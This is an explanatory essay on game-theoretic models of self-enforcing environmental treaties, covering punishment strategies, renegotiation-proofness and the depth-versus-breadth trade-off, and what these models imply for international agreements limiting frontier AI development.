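# What models of self-enforcing environmental agreements imply for limits on AI

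## What makes an international agreement self-enforcing?

A self-enforcing agreement is one that every member wants to join and keep, even though no outsider can force them to. Economists developed the theory in the 1990s, mostly to explain why some environmental treaties attract nearly every country while others attract few or change little. It uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The theory covers any problem in which a country bears the cost of an action and every country shares the benefit. This action is called restraint, which means cutting emissions in the environmental models and holding back the development of AI in more recent ones.

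### Why no court can hold a state to a treaty

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* contains the general rules on treaties. Under Article 26, every treaty in force legally binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. But under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Many treaties also have a clause that lets parties withdraw. Where a treaty has none, Article 56 still lets a state leave on twelve months' notice if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

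Courts also depend on states' consent. The International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, can hear a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. They may accept it for a single dispute, through a clause in a treaty (over 300 treaties have one), or by a general declaration, to which they can attach reservations. Once the court has jurisdiction, its judgments are binding and final. But a state that never signed a treaty, or that left it properly, has broken no promise for the court to rule on. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

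States do withdraw from climate agreements. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, in 2011 after finding its commitments costly to meet. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that the United States left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty in which nearly all countries pledged to limit emissions, on January 27, 2026, and is due to leave the underlying UN climate convention in 2027. As a rough indication of the damage, Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme now projects about 0.1 °C more warming than it did a year earlier and attributes the change to the American withdrawal.

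The members of an international agreement have to enforce it themselves, and the law gives them few ways to do so. If one party commits a serious breach of a multilateral treaty, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the others, by unanimous agreement, to suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or among all parties. Their remedy is to stop meeting their own obligations too. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett argues that negotiators should work out what kind of agreement the members could enforce before they negotiate how much each will cut. In his view, the Kyoto negotiators did this in the wrong order, concentrating on emission limits and giving little thought to what would keep countries in.

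### The prisoner's dilemma

Take two countries, each of which can either show restraint or not. Restraint by either country gives both of them a benefit *b* and costs the restrained country *c*. Fujita and Takashima (2016), in *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements*, assume that 2*b* > *c* > *b*. Since *c* is larger than *b*, a country loses by restraining alone. Since 2*b* is larger than *c*, both gain if both restrain. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, uses an example with *b* = 3 and *c* = 4, which gives these payoffs (country A's first, then country B's):

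| | B restrains | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A does not** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B restrains, A gets 2 by restraining and 3 by not. If B does not, A gets −1 by restraining and 0 by not. Restraint leaves A worse off by *c* − *b* = 1 in both cases, so A does not restrain, whatever it expects B to do. The same is true for B, so both get 0 when they could have had 2 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Each is tempted to free ride, which means enjoying the benefits of others' restraint without restraining oneself.

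With *n* countries the condition becomes *nb* > *c* > *b*. If *z* of them restrain, each restrained country gets *bz* − *c* and each of the others gets *bz*. Suppose *b* is 3, *c* is 4 and there are five countries. If all five restrain, each gets 5 × 3 − 4 = 11. A country that drops out while the other four continue gets 4 × 3 = 12, but if all five drop out, they get nothing. With 200 countries, each gets 596 under full restraint, and a lone free rider gets 597. The gain from dropping out is still 1, because a country that stops restraining saves its cost of 4 and loses only the 3 from its own contribution. Each of the other 199 countries also loses 3, but the country that drops out doesn't count their losses.

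The model is crude because it assumes that all countries are alike, that benefits add up linearly, and that free riders cannot be excluded from them. The last assumption fits the ozone layer and the climate, but Barrett warns that it does not fit trade agreements, whose members can limit their concessions to one another. He also warns against confusing the prisoner's dilemma with a coordination game, in which each party wants to do what the others are doing, so an agreement needs no enforcement once everyone expects it to hold. In a prisoner's dilemma, a party can still want to cheat when it expects all the others to show restraint.

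### Repetition and the grim threat

If the game is played only once, cooperation cannot be sustained. But countries deal with each other year after year, so a country that cheats now may be worse off later as a result. How much that later loss matters to the country depends on its discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. A payoff of 1 is worth δ now if it arrives next period, δ² if it arrives the period after, and so on. A country with δ = 0.9 is patient, while one with δ = 0.1 gives little weight to the future.

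The simplest way to use the future is the grim strategy. Both countries restrain for as long as both have always done so, and if either ever fails to, neither restrains again. A country thinking of cheating then has two streams of payoffs to compare. If it complies, it gets 2*b* − *c* in every period, which is worth (2*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) in total. If it cheats, it gets *b* once and 0 for ever after. The agreement holds if

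(2*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to δ ≥ (*c* − *b*)/*b*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 4, the threshold is 1/3. At δ = 1/2, complying is worth 2/(1 − 1/2) = 4 and cheating is worth 3, so both countries comply. At δ = 1/5, complying is worth only 2.5, which is less than cheating, so the agreement fails.

A threat works only if the countries that made it would carry it out. Grim passes one test of whether they would. Once the other country has stopped for good, a country that restrains alone gets −1 a period instead of 0, so neither wants to return to restraint by itself. Game theorists call such a plan subgame perfect, meaning that whatever has happened so far, no country gains by departing from its part while the others keep to theirs.

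The same algebra for *n* countries gives δ ≥ (*c* − *b*)/((*n* − 1)*b*). In the example that is 1/3 for two countries, 1/12 for five and 1/597 for 200. By this formula, global treaties should be the easiest to sustain, because a country that cheats loses the restraint of so many others. Results of this kind, known as folk theorems, imply that any number of countries can sustain full cooperation if they are patient enough. Barrett objects that the repeated game therefore "can't explain why countries don't always cooperate". He thinks the flaw is in the punishment, because the diplomats who negotiated a treaty can meet again after a violation, and all of them would rather go back to 2 a period than stay at 0 forever.

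### Refusing to join, and joining to cheat

In the repeated game, a country either restrains itself or defects. Defection can mean staying out of the treaty, which is a failure of participation, or joining and then breaking its terms, which is a failure of compliance. Under international law, parties have a duty to comply, but no state has a duty to join.

Confusing compliance with participation has muddled a long argument about whether treaties need punishments. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes held that states keep their treaties largely because they accept the norm that treaties bind, and that sanctions are rare and mostly useless. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom looked at the same record of good compliance and replied that states comply because they avoid signing anything demanding. Barrett assumes, with the Chayeses, that every signatory keeps its word, and finds that free riding survives,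 because a country that does not want to pay can stay out without breaking the norm.

Barrett also argues that a treaty able to deter countries from leaving gets compliance "free of charge". The worst a cheating member can do is behave like a non-member, so a punishment big enough to stop it from leaving is also big enough to stop any smaller offence. He points to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, which threatens non-members with trade sanctions. The treaty did not specify a punishment for non-compliance, but when Russia looked likely to break its commitments, it was enough for members to hint at restricting trade with Russia too.

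Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, argues the opposite, that compliance may be harder to secure than membership. After deciding at the start to join, a country must still decide every day whether to comply. If it refuses to join, the others know and scale back their own restraint, but if it joins and cheats, it benefits from their full restraint until somebody notices. The two views differ because Barrett's model assumes that every action is public, which makes a violation as visible as a withdrawal. Harstad's argument is stronger where violations can stay hidden for a while.

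### Depth and breadth

Two measures describe how much an agreement achieves. Its breadth is how many of the relevant countries are members. Its depth is how much more restraint each member must show than it would without the agreement. For example, the Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required each signatory to cut its sulphur emissions by at least 30 percent from their 1980 level by 1993. For a country already heading for a 25 percent cut, the treaty's depth was only five percentage points. Countries can free ride even when all of them are members, because, as Barrett observes, each can still provide too little.

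In the yes-or-no model depth is fixed, since a country restrains or it does not. To let it vary, write *x* for a country's restraint, (*a*/2)*x*² for its cost and *m* for the number of members, and let each unit of restraint give every other country *b*. The cost rises with the square of *x*, so each further step of restraint is dearer than the one before. Harstad works through the grim threat in a model of this kind. Each period a complying member gets *b*(*m* − 1)*x* from the others and pays (*a*/2)*x*². A cheat gets the same benefit for one period without paying, and then nothing. The members comply as long as

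*x* ≤ 2δ*b*(*m* − 1)/*a*.

The best depth for the members is *x* = *b*(*m* − 1)/*a*, which they can sustain if δ is at least 1/2. Less patient countries can still sustain a shallower treaty. The formula also implies that a treaty with more members can be deeper. Yet Barrett and Harstad both describe a choice between deep treaties with few members and shallow treaties with many. That choice must come from the requirement that members be willing to carry out the punishments, because the grim threat does not produce it.

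### From emissions to AI

An agreement on AI might limit the training of new systems, the computing power (compute) that developers use, or the deployment of finished systems. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a ceiling on training compute and notes that progress would continue under it through better data and algorithms. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a broader package, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would declare their compute, train only in audited data centres and pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Gan's model includes danger from systems already in use as well as from training stronger ones, which is a reason to limit deployment too. Researchers have turned to environmental treaties for precedents because the problem looks familiar: each country bears the burden of its own restraint,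 everyone benefits from a safer world, and there is no world government. Finke likens the risk of extinction to that from nuclear and biological weapons, and the economic gains that countries would forgo to the economic cost of environmental rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses the UN climate convention as an example of the broad framework treaty that some scholars want for AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) looks to the Montreal Protocol but cautions that AI moves faster and has more immediate consequences for competition between its developers.

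In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that other heads of American AI firms voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. The standard objection is that states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing on while the others pause, even if all would be better off with a mutual moratorium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes this objection and then disputes it.

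It matters a good deal who the members would be. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that a regime of restraint could start with an agreement between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies, and warns that coordination would become harder if AI development spread to more countries. Barrett sees "a huge qualitative difference" between a prisoner's dilemma with two players and one with three. If the environmental models are right about treaties, do they limit how deep an agreement to restrain AI can go? If so, does the limit apply to two powers, or only once many states have to take part?

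## Why does a punishment have to survive renegotiation?

The grim threat fails once the parties can renegotiate after a violation. In the two-country example, the country that cheated and its victim would both rather return to a payoff of 2 a period than stay at 0, so neither has a reason to insist on the punishment.

A country that is thinking of cheating can foresee the renegotiation. If the other country forgives it at once, the cheater gets 3 in the period when it cheats and 2 in every period after that, which is better than 2 throughout, so the threat of punishment does not deter cheating. Barrett adds that the folk theorems assume countries can agree on a cooperative plan in the first period, and it would be arbitrary to suppose that they lose this ability after a violation. They also cannot credibly promise never to renegotiate, since they could renegotiate that promise too.

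Fujita and Takashima show that tit-for-tat, a seemingly more forgiving strategy in which each country copies what the other did in the previous period, fails even if the countries never meet to renegotiate. Suppose B cheats once and then goes back to copying A. In the next period B restrains itself and A does not, and they then swap roles every period forever. Each country alternates between 3 and −1, an average of 1 per period. A would get 2 per period if it ignored the violation, so a patient country would not carry out the punishment.

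### Weak and strong renegotiation-proofness

In 1989 the economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin proposed a formal test for this problem. An agreement here is a complete plan for what each party does after every possible course of events, including violations. At any point in the plan, each party can work out what it expects to get from then on. The agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame perfect and contains no two points such that every party would be strictly better off at one than at the other. *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement* (Ali, Miller and Yang, 2017) uses a version of this condition that also rules out any lottery over several points that every party would prefer to the point they are at. Grim fails because its plan contains both a point worth 2 a period to each country and a point worth 0 to each.

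A punishment passes the weak test if at least one party would not gain from cancelling it, so a punishment that somebody profits from has a chance of surviving renegotiation.

The weak version requires that the parties never all prefer to switch to another point in the same agreement. A plan in which nobody ever shows restraint passes, because every point in it is worth 0. Farrell and Maskin's strong version also requires that the parties never all prefer to switch to another weakly renegotiation-proof agreement. Doing nothing then fails whenever a better agreement of this kind exists. The strong version is closer to what diplomats can do, since they can replace the text they are reopening with a different one, but in some games no agreement passes it. Most work on environmental treaties uses the weak version.

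### Getting-Even

According to *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Helland and Hovi, 2004), Farrell conjectured in 1983 that no cooperative agreement in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could survive renegotiation. Eric van Damme proved him wrong for two players in 1989 with the idea of penance, in which the violator restrains itself for a while and the other player does not. The game theorist Roger Myerson named this strategy Getting-Even, and Barrett extended it to *n* countries.

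The rule is that a country restrains unless some other country has failed to restrain more often than it has. Suppose that five countries follow it and that one of them cheats once. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 4, the payoffs are:

| | The violator | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Before the violation | 5*b* − *c* = 11 | 5*b* − *c* = 11 |
| Period of the violation | 4*b* = 12 | 4*b* − *c* = 8 |
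| Period of penance | *b* − *c* = −1 | *b* = 3 |
| Every period afterwards | 11 | 11 |

In the penance period, the other four countries have fewer past failures to restrain, so they stop restraining and the violator restrains alone. By the end of the period, all five have failed to restrain exactly once, and cooperation resumes. A country that cheats for twenty periods must do twenty periods of penance, whereas tit-for-tat would end its punishment after one.

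Nobody wants to depart from this plan alone, provided the countries are patient enough. A country that cheats gains *c* − *b* at once. In the next period it loses the restraint of the *n* − 1 others, which is worth δ(*n* − 1)*b* to it now. It therefore complies if

δ(*n* − 1)*b* ≥ *c* − *b*.

In the five-country example, the gain is 1 and the loss is 12δ, so any δ of at least 1/12 is enough. The grim threat has the same threshold, so one period of penance deters as effectively as a permanent breakdown.

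A violator must also be willing to do its penance. If it refuses, it gains *c* − *b* once more but delays the others' return to restraint by one period, which loses it δ(*n* − 1)*b*, so the condition is the same as before.

Finally, the others must be willing to punish. A punisher that restrains alongside the violator loses *c* − *b*. It then has the cleanest record, so the rule lets it skip restraint in the next period while all the others restrain, and it recovers *c* − *b* one period late. Because that gain is discounted by δ, its net loss is (1 − δ)(*c* − *b*), so it does better to punish on time.

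### How many countries can punish credibly

Those checks take the countries one at a time, and grim passed checks of that sort too. The harder test is whether the punishers would forgive together. During the penance each of them gets *b*, the benefit of the violator's restraint. If they forgave and all *n* countries restrained, each would get *nb* − *c*. The violator always prefers forgiveness, so the agreement holds only if the punishers do not:

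*b* ≥ *nb* − *c*, which simplifies to *n* ≤ 1 + *c*/*b*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 4 the limit is 2⅓, so two countries can sustain full cooperation but three cannot. With two countries, the victim gets 3 from the penance and 2 from forgiving, so it insists on the penance. With three, the punishers each get 3 by punishing and 5 by forgiving, so they prefer to forgive. With five, forgiving gives them 11 and punishing still gives them 3. Greater patience does not raise the limit, because the discount factor does not appear in the condition.

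Punishers harm one another when they suspend restraint. Each saves *c* but loses the benefit of restraint by all *n* − 1 punishers, which is (*n* − 1)*b*. As membership grows, this loss increases while the saving stays the same. A large membership therefore makes the grim threat a stronger deterrent to cheating, but carrying it out also does more harm to the punishers.

Barrett contrasts this example with one in which *b* = 1 and *c* = 149. The limit is then 150, about the number of countries in the world in the mid-1980s. But full restraint by 150 countries gives each only 150 − 149 = 1, or 150 in total. If *b* were 3 and *c* were 4, full restraint would give 150 countries 446 each, or 66,900 in total, but no more than two could sustain a full agreement.

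The condition *nb* − *c* ≤ *b* means that full cooperation can last only if it is worth no more to each country than the restraint of one country. The limit is therefore tightest where cooperation is worth most. *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Barrett 1999) presents the result as a formal proof of the economist Mancur Olson's conjecture that only small groups can cooperate fully, except that the largest group that can do so varies by problem, from fewer than three countries to 200 or more. The worth of cooperation here is the gain over what countries would do without a treaty. Banning the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer had enormous benefits, but Barrett argues that every industrial country would have wanted to ban them by itself, so the treaty had less to add.

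His formula is slightly more general than the one above. It allows each country's restraint to be worth more to restrained countries (*d*) than to free riders (*b*), and the limit becomes (*b* + *c*)/*d*. With *b* = 2, *d* = 3 and *c* = 10, for instance, a group of seven countries faces a prisoner's dilemma, but at most four could sustain full cooperation. The working paper misprints this ratio as less than 2, which would rule out even two countries. Its own inequality for a prisoner's dilemma implies *b* > 2*d* − *c*, which puts the ratio above 2.

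Barrett argues in an appendix that having only some of the other countries punish a violator would not help, because any bystander that keeps restraining gets less than it would if everyone forgave the violator. He finds the same limit even if the bystanders and punishers can compensate one another. But his proof requires every country except the violator to prefer the punishment, or at least to do no worse on average. Weak renegotiation-proofness is a less demanding condition, since one unwilling party is enough to block a new deal, and later models with designated punishers rely on this difference.

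The limit also depends on the kind of benefit at stake. Ali and colleagues study a community whose members meet in pairs, each making an effort that benefits only the partner. After a violation, the violator makes an effort for its next partner and gets nothing in return, while all the other pairs carry on as before. If every member can see what all the others do, the possibility of renegotiation does the community no harm, however large the community is. Ali and colleagues attribute earlier, more pessimistic results partly to the assumption that innocent and guilty parties behave alike during a punishment. Barrett's punishers do behave differently from the violator, but they cannot punish only the violator, because a country that stops cutting its emissions takes the benefit away from all the other members too.

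### Do people forgive when it pays?

The theory assumes that wronged parties will forgive a cheat if all of them gain by it. *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) tested this on undergraduates at Case Western Reserve University in a two-period game modelled on price-fixing. In the first period, each player earned 60 points if both chose the high price. If one chose the medium price instead, that player earned 114 and the other lost 24. In the second period, each earned 120 if both chose high and 30 if both chose low, and in either case neither could gain by changing price alone.

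Players could therefore deter cheating by threatening to go low in the second period. But once somebody had cheated, both would do better to drop the threat and go high. If they can talk at that moment, renegotiation theory predicts that they will forgive the cheating, and that cooperation in the first period will disappear because everyone expects this.

The students played up to twenty rounds, each with a new partner. Nobody could communicate in the first ten, and by the tenth 86 percent were choosing the low price in the first period. After that, 64 students could chat before each game, and another 76 could chat both before each game and between its two periods.

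The students often forgave cheating. After one player had cheated on an agreement, someone proposed choosing high in 89 percent of the conversations, and 64 percent of the pairs with such a proposal then did so. Players whose partner had cheated chose high in the second period 65 percent of the time if they could chat again, compared with 45 percent if they could chat only beforehand. Explicit threats to choose low appeared in 1.7 percent of opening conversations when players could chat again later, compared with 14.1 percent when they could not. Cheaters gained 10 points on average in the first two rounds with chat and 35 points four rounds later.

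Yet cooperation was higher and steadier among the students who could renegotiate than in any other version of the experiment, contrary to the prediction that it would collapse. Cooper and Kühn attribute this to scolding. Of the players whose partner had cheated, 73 percent told the partner off, one of them with "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". Of the 76 students, the 56 who never received a rebuke cheated on 2 percent of their agreements. The other 20 cheated on 49 percent, and on 52 percent after a first rebuke, so scolding did not reform them. The explanation is partly guesswork, because nobody can observe how much well-behaved players fear a rebuke they never receive.

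It is also unclear how far this result applies to governments. Cooper and Kühn doubt that it extends automatically even to firms, whose managers may see breaking an agreement as a normal part of business and care more about their colleagues' opinion than a competitor's. Diplomats are in a similar position. The finding about forgiveness probably applies to governments better than the finding about shame, because forgiveness requires only that both sides can see what they would gain.

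Other experiments come closer to the theory's prediction. Andersson and Wengström (2012), in *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, found that players cooperated more when they could send messages before a multi-stage game, but the increase was significantly smaller if they could also communicate between stages. When Cooper and Kühn restricted their players to a fixed menu of messages, a second chance to communicate made little difference to cooperation. They suspect that the menu kept players from scolding.

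Helland and Hovi tested Barrett's formula with 40 students in Oslo. In each round, a student could keep a sum of money or give it up to raise everyone's payoff by 3, and the game continued to another round with probability 0.9. This sum, which corresponds to *c* in the formula, was 6, 12 or 21. According to the formula, a higher cost should allow more members, with three at a cost of 6, five at 12 and eight at 21, or seven at 21 after accounting for discounting.

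| Group size | Cost | Predicted share contributing | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 60% | 42.7% |
| 5 | 12 | 100% | 17.1% |
| 10 | 6 | 30% | 49.5% |
| 10 | 12 | 50% | 33.0% |
| 10 | 21 | 70% | 22.7% |

Contributions fell as the cost rose, the opposite of the prediction. They still fell when the experimenters explained Getting-Even to the students and told them who was supposed to contribute. With these instructions, the contribution rate in groups of five fell from 54.1 percent at the low cost to 16.4 percent at the high cost.

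These results are evidence against the formula as a forecast of how many countries will cooperate, but weaker evidence against it as an upper limit. Doing nothing is always weakly renegotiation-proof, so a group that falls short of the limit does not contradict it. The groups of ten with a low cost did exceed the limit, averaging about five contributors when the limit was three. But people in such experiments typically contribute 40 to 60 percent even when they play only once and cannot punish anyone, so generosity probably explains part of the excess.

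The Oslo students also could not talk to one another, so no violator could propose a fresh start. Van Damme thought this should not matter, since players can work out the reasons to forgive without anyone stating them. Barrett suggested that talking might matter, and the rise from 45 to 65 percent in the American experiment supports him.

### Reputation and domestic law

Governments may have reasons to punish that the models' payoffs don't include. A government that waives a penalty may look weak to the next violator, and a domestic statute may impose the penalty even if diplomats would rather waive it. If states keep their promises because the law requires it, as the Chayeses argued, they might also keep a promise to punish.

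Barrett accepts that if members would carry out whatever their treaty laid down, full cooperation among any number of countries could be sustained by a treaty under which all restrain as long as everyone does, and all stop if anyone cheats. But he argues that members choose their actions jointly, and a norm of keeping agreements does not stop them from agreeing to replace the punishment with something better for all of them. In his model, countries always keep their word once they have joined. Members find restraint worthwhile only if there are more than *c*/*b* of them, and once there are just enough, no other country wants to join. With *b* = 3, *c* = 4 and five countries, two join and three free ride. Full membership is again possible only if *n* is at most 1 + *c*/*b*.

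A concern for reputation relaxes the limit. Suppose that carrying out the punishment is worth an extra *r* to each punisher. The condition then becomes *b* + *r* ≥ *nb* − *c*. In the running example, *r* must be at least 2 for three countries, 8 for five and 593 for 200. Reputation could plausibly sustain a small agreement, but for it to sustain a global one, the value of looking firm would have to grow with the number of countries.

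Such motives can also work on the violator, as the rebukes did in the laboratory. In *Three Essays on International Environmental Agreements*, Mohr (2014) assumes that countries care about equity and efficiency as well as their own gain. In his model, the more they care about equity and efficiency, the more a punished country loses, so less patient countries can sustain cooperation too.

Domestic law is harder to dismiss as a way to commit a government to a punishment. The penance in Getting-Even is short, so a statute only has to take longer to amend than the punishment lasts, and legislatures are often slower than diplomats. But legislators considering a repeal face the same choice between *b* and *nb* − *c* as the diplomats do, and American sanctions laws commonly let the president waive the penalty without a repeal.

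## Why do the models predict treaties that are deep with few members or broad and shallow?

The limit of 1 + *c*/*b* members applies to agreements that require full restraint. When a problem involves more countries than that, either some of them stay out or all of them join and each does less. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* credits Scott Barrett with the resulting prediction that environmental agreements have either many signatories that promise very little or a few that promise a lot.

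Economists have reached this prediction in two ways, which are easy to confuse but give different numbers. In the first, they assume that members always comply, and work out which countries would join. In the second, they assume that every country has joined, that any of them might cheat, and that they can all renegotiate afterwards, and work out how much restraint the treaty can require.

### The participation game

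The first approach comes from Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and a 1993 paper by Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco. In its models, each country first decides whether to join the treaty. The members then jointly choose their restraint to maximize their combined payoff, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

A treaty is stable in this game if no member would do better by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would do better by joining (external stability). *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces both conditions to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels.

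Harstad works through the game with the model in which depth varies. There *x* counts only the restraint that a country would not have shown anyway, so an outsider's *x* is 0. The *m* members choose the depth that is best for them, *x* = (*m* − 1)*b*/*a*, which gives each of them

*b*²(*m* − 1)²/*a* − *b*²(*m* − 1)²/2*a* = *b*²(*m* − 1)²/2*a*.

Suppose one member leaves. The *m* − 1 that remain have one country fewer to take into account, so each lowers its restraint to (*m* − 2)*b*/*a*. The country that left still benefits from all of this restraint and pays nothing, so it gets *b*²(*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/*a*. Staying is at least as good if

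(*m* − 1)/2 ≥ *m* − 2, which simplifies to *m* ≤ 3.

With *a* and *b* both equal to 1, the payoffs are:

| Members | Restraint of each | Payoff to a member | Payoff if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 9 | 40.5 | 72 |

The same table shows external stability. An outsider facing two members gets 2 whether it joins or not. If it faces three, it gets 4.5 by joining and 6 by staying out. Treaties of two or three members are therefore stable, and if indifferent countries join, the treaty has three. No treaty is also a stable outcome, since no country gains by being the only member.

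Neither *a* nor *b* affects the answer. If *b* doubles, the members choose twice as much restraint and each unit is worth twice as much, so the payoffs from staying and from leaving both quadruple. If *a* doubles, both payoffs halve.

Large treaties fail because the remaining members respond only mildly when one leaves. Each cuts its restraint by only *b*/*a*, so the leaver loses *b*²(*m* − 1)/*a* in total. It saves *b*²(*m* − 1)²/2*a* by leaving. The saving grows with the square of *m* − 1, while the loss grows only in proportion to *m* − 1, and the saving is larger when the treaty has more than three members. The remaining members could threaten to cut their restraint further, but they would not carry out the threat because it would make them worse off.

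*The economics of international agreements* (Barrett 1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives an example with ten countries. Without a treaty, each gets 3,800. With a three-member treaty, members get 4,600 and outsiders 6,200. If all ten cooperated, each would get 20,000, but any one of them could leave and get 32,600. The three-member treaty raises the world total from 38,000 to 57,200, which is about 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation, where the total would be 200,000. The same formulas give 45 percent for five countries and 0.03 percent for 200.

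It is hard to see how such a treaty would come about, because outsiders get a higher payoff than members and so every country would rather stay out. Barrett's yes-or-no version, in which two countries out of five join when *b* = 3 and *c* = 4, has the same difficulty. Barrett compares it to the game of chicken, because each country wants others to join but will join if there would otherwise be no treaty. If countries decide in turn, the first three stay out and the last two have to join, so a country does better by refusing early.

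### How far the three-member result depends on its assumptions

The number three comes from assuming linear benefits and quadratic costs. The FAO report also gives Barrett's results for other assumptions. A different cost function produced two members. Diminishing benefits with a constant cost per unit produced none. With diminishing benefits and quadratic costs, anywhere from no countries to all of them could join, depending on the parameters. But when many countries shared the problem, large memberships appeared only where full cooperation was barely better than no cooperation. For models with quadratic benefits and costs, Grabisch and colleagues cite a later, tighter limit of four members, however many countries there are.

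The result also depends on what a country expects to happen after it leaves. The standard game assumes that the other members stay. If countries look further ahead, larger treaties can be stable. Take the treaty of five in the table, and suppose that countries can leave but not rejoin. If one left, the remaining four would be unstable, so another would leave and three would remain. The first country to leave would end up with 6, less than the 8 it gets as a member, so no country leaves. By the same reasoning, a treaty of eight is stable, but treaties of six and seven are not. Harstad notes that some stable sizes can be quite large.

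At the other extreme, the economists Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assumed that any departure would destroy the whole treaty, so every member would do better to stay. But this threat has the same weakness as the grim strategy. With *a* and *b* equal to 1, if one of ten members left, the other nine would still get 32 each if they kept the treaty going and nothing if they gave it up.

Another assumption is that there can be only one treaty. In the linear model, an outsider's choices don't affect what members want to do, so outsiders could form their own treaties. Ten countries could form three stable treaties of three members each, with one country left over. This would triple the gain, from 12 to 36 percent of what full cooperation would achieve. The gain would still be small, but a limit of three members per treaty may not mean that only three countries will act.

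### Why modest treaties attract more members

So far the members have always chosen the depth that is best for them jointly. Suppose that they negotiate less ambitiously, and each gives the other members' payoffs only a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Harstad uses this to represent talks in which each country pledges its own contribution. Restraint falls to *x* = *w*(*m* − 1)*b*/*a*, and the condition for staying becomes

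*m* ≤ 1 + 2/*w*.

The limit is three members when *w* = 1, five when *w* = 0.5, and 21 when *w* = 0.1. A less ambitious treaty requires less of each member, so more countries are willing to stay.

At the maximum membership, each country's restraint is 2*b*/*a* whatever the value of *w*, so members of the 21-country treaty restrain themselves as much as members of the three-country one. When *a* and *b* equal 1, each member of either treaty contributes 2 units of restraint, but its payoff is 38 in the larger treaty and 2 in the smaller. The larger treaty is shallow only compared with the best outcome for 21 countries, in which each contributes 20 units and receives a payoff of 200.

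If membership could always grow in this way, there would be no reason to prefer a narrow treaty. Harstad finds that the choice between narrow and broad arises only when something limits that growth. There may be few other countries worth recruiting, or a core of countries may be committed to joining however demanding the terms, so that modest terms ask less of them than they would accept. A broad treaty is better when there are many potential members and few are committed to joining regardless of the terms. Harstad uses this to explain the move from the narrow Kyoto Protocol to the broad Paris Agreement.

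Broad treaties may also be less durable. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) models treaties whose members cooperate only partly. In this model, a small coalition can grow large over time, but the choice is between narrow, deep treaties that last and broad, shallow ones that are short-lived.

### The consensus treaty

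The participation game leaves out cheating. *Consensus Treaties* (Barrett 2002) takes the second approach, in which every country is a member and the treaty is as deep as full membership can support. Each country can now choose any fraction *q* of full restraint, which costs it *cq* and gives every country a benefit of *bq*. Costs are linear, unlike in the participation game.

The treaty requires the same level of restraint, *q*, from every country. If one country cheats, it must show full restraint in the next period while the others lower theirs to some level *p*. Everyone then returns to *q*. In Getting-Even, the punishers drop all restraint, so *p* is 0. A milder punishment, with a higher *p*, harms the punishers less, so they are less eager to cancel it.

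Fujita and Takashima derive the greatest depth from two conditions, assuming that countries are very patient. Let π be each country's payoff per period when everyone complies. A violator that refuses its penance for good gets *b*(*n* − 1)*p* a period from the others' remaining restraint. To make it give in, this must be no more than it would get by returning to the treaty:

*b*(*n* − 1)*p* ≤ π.

This puts a ceiling on *p*, because punishers that do too much leave the violator comfortable. The punishers, for their part, must not all prefer to forgive. During the penance each gets the benefit of the violator's full restraint and of the punishers' reduced restraint, less its own cost:

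*b* + *b*(*n* − 1)*p* − *cp* ≥ π.

When *n* is greater than 1 + *c*/*b*, a punisher gains more from the punishers' combined restraint than it pays for its own share, so this condition puts a floor under *p*. The two together are

(π − *b*)/(*b*(*n* − 1) − *c*) ≤ *p* ≤ π/(*b*(*n* − 1)).

Some value of *p* satisfies both only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling. Multiplying out and cancelling gives

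π ≤ *b*²(*n* − 1)/*c*.

Full restraint would give each country *nb* − *c*, so the greatest depth, as a fraction of full restraint, is the cap divided by *nb* − *c*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 4:

| Countries | Payoff under full restraint | Cap | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 90% |
| 10 | 26 | 20.25 | 78% |
| 200 | 596 | 447.75 | 75% |

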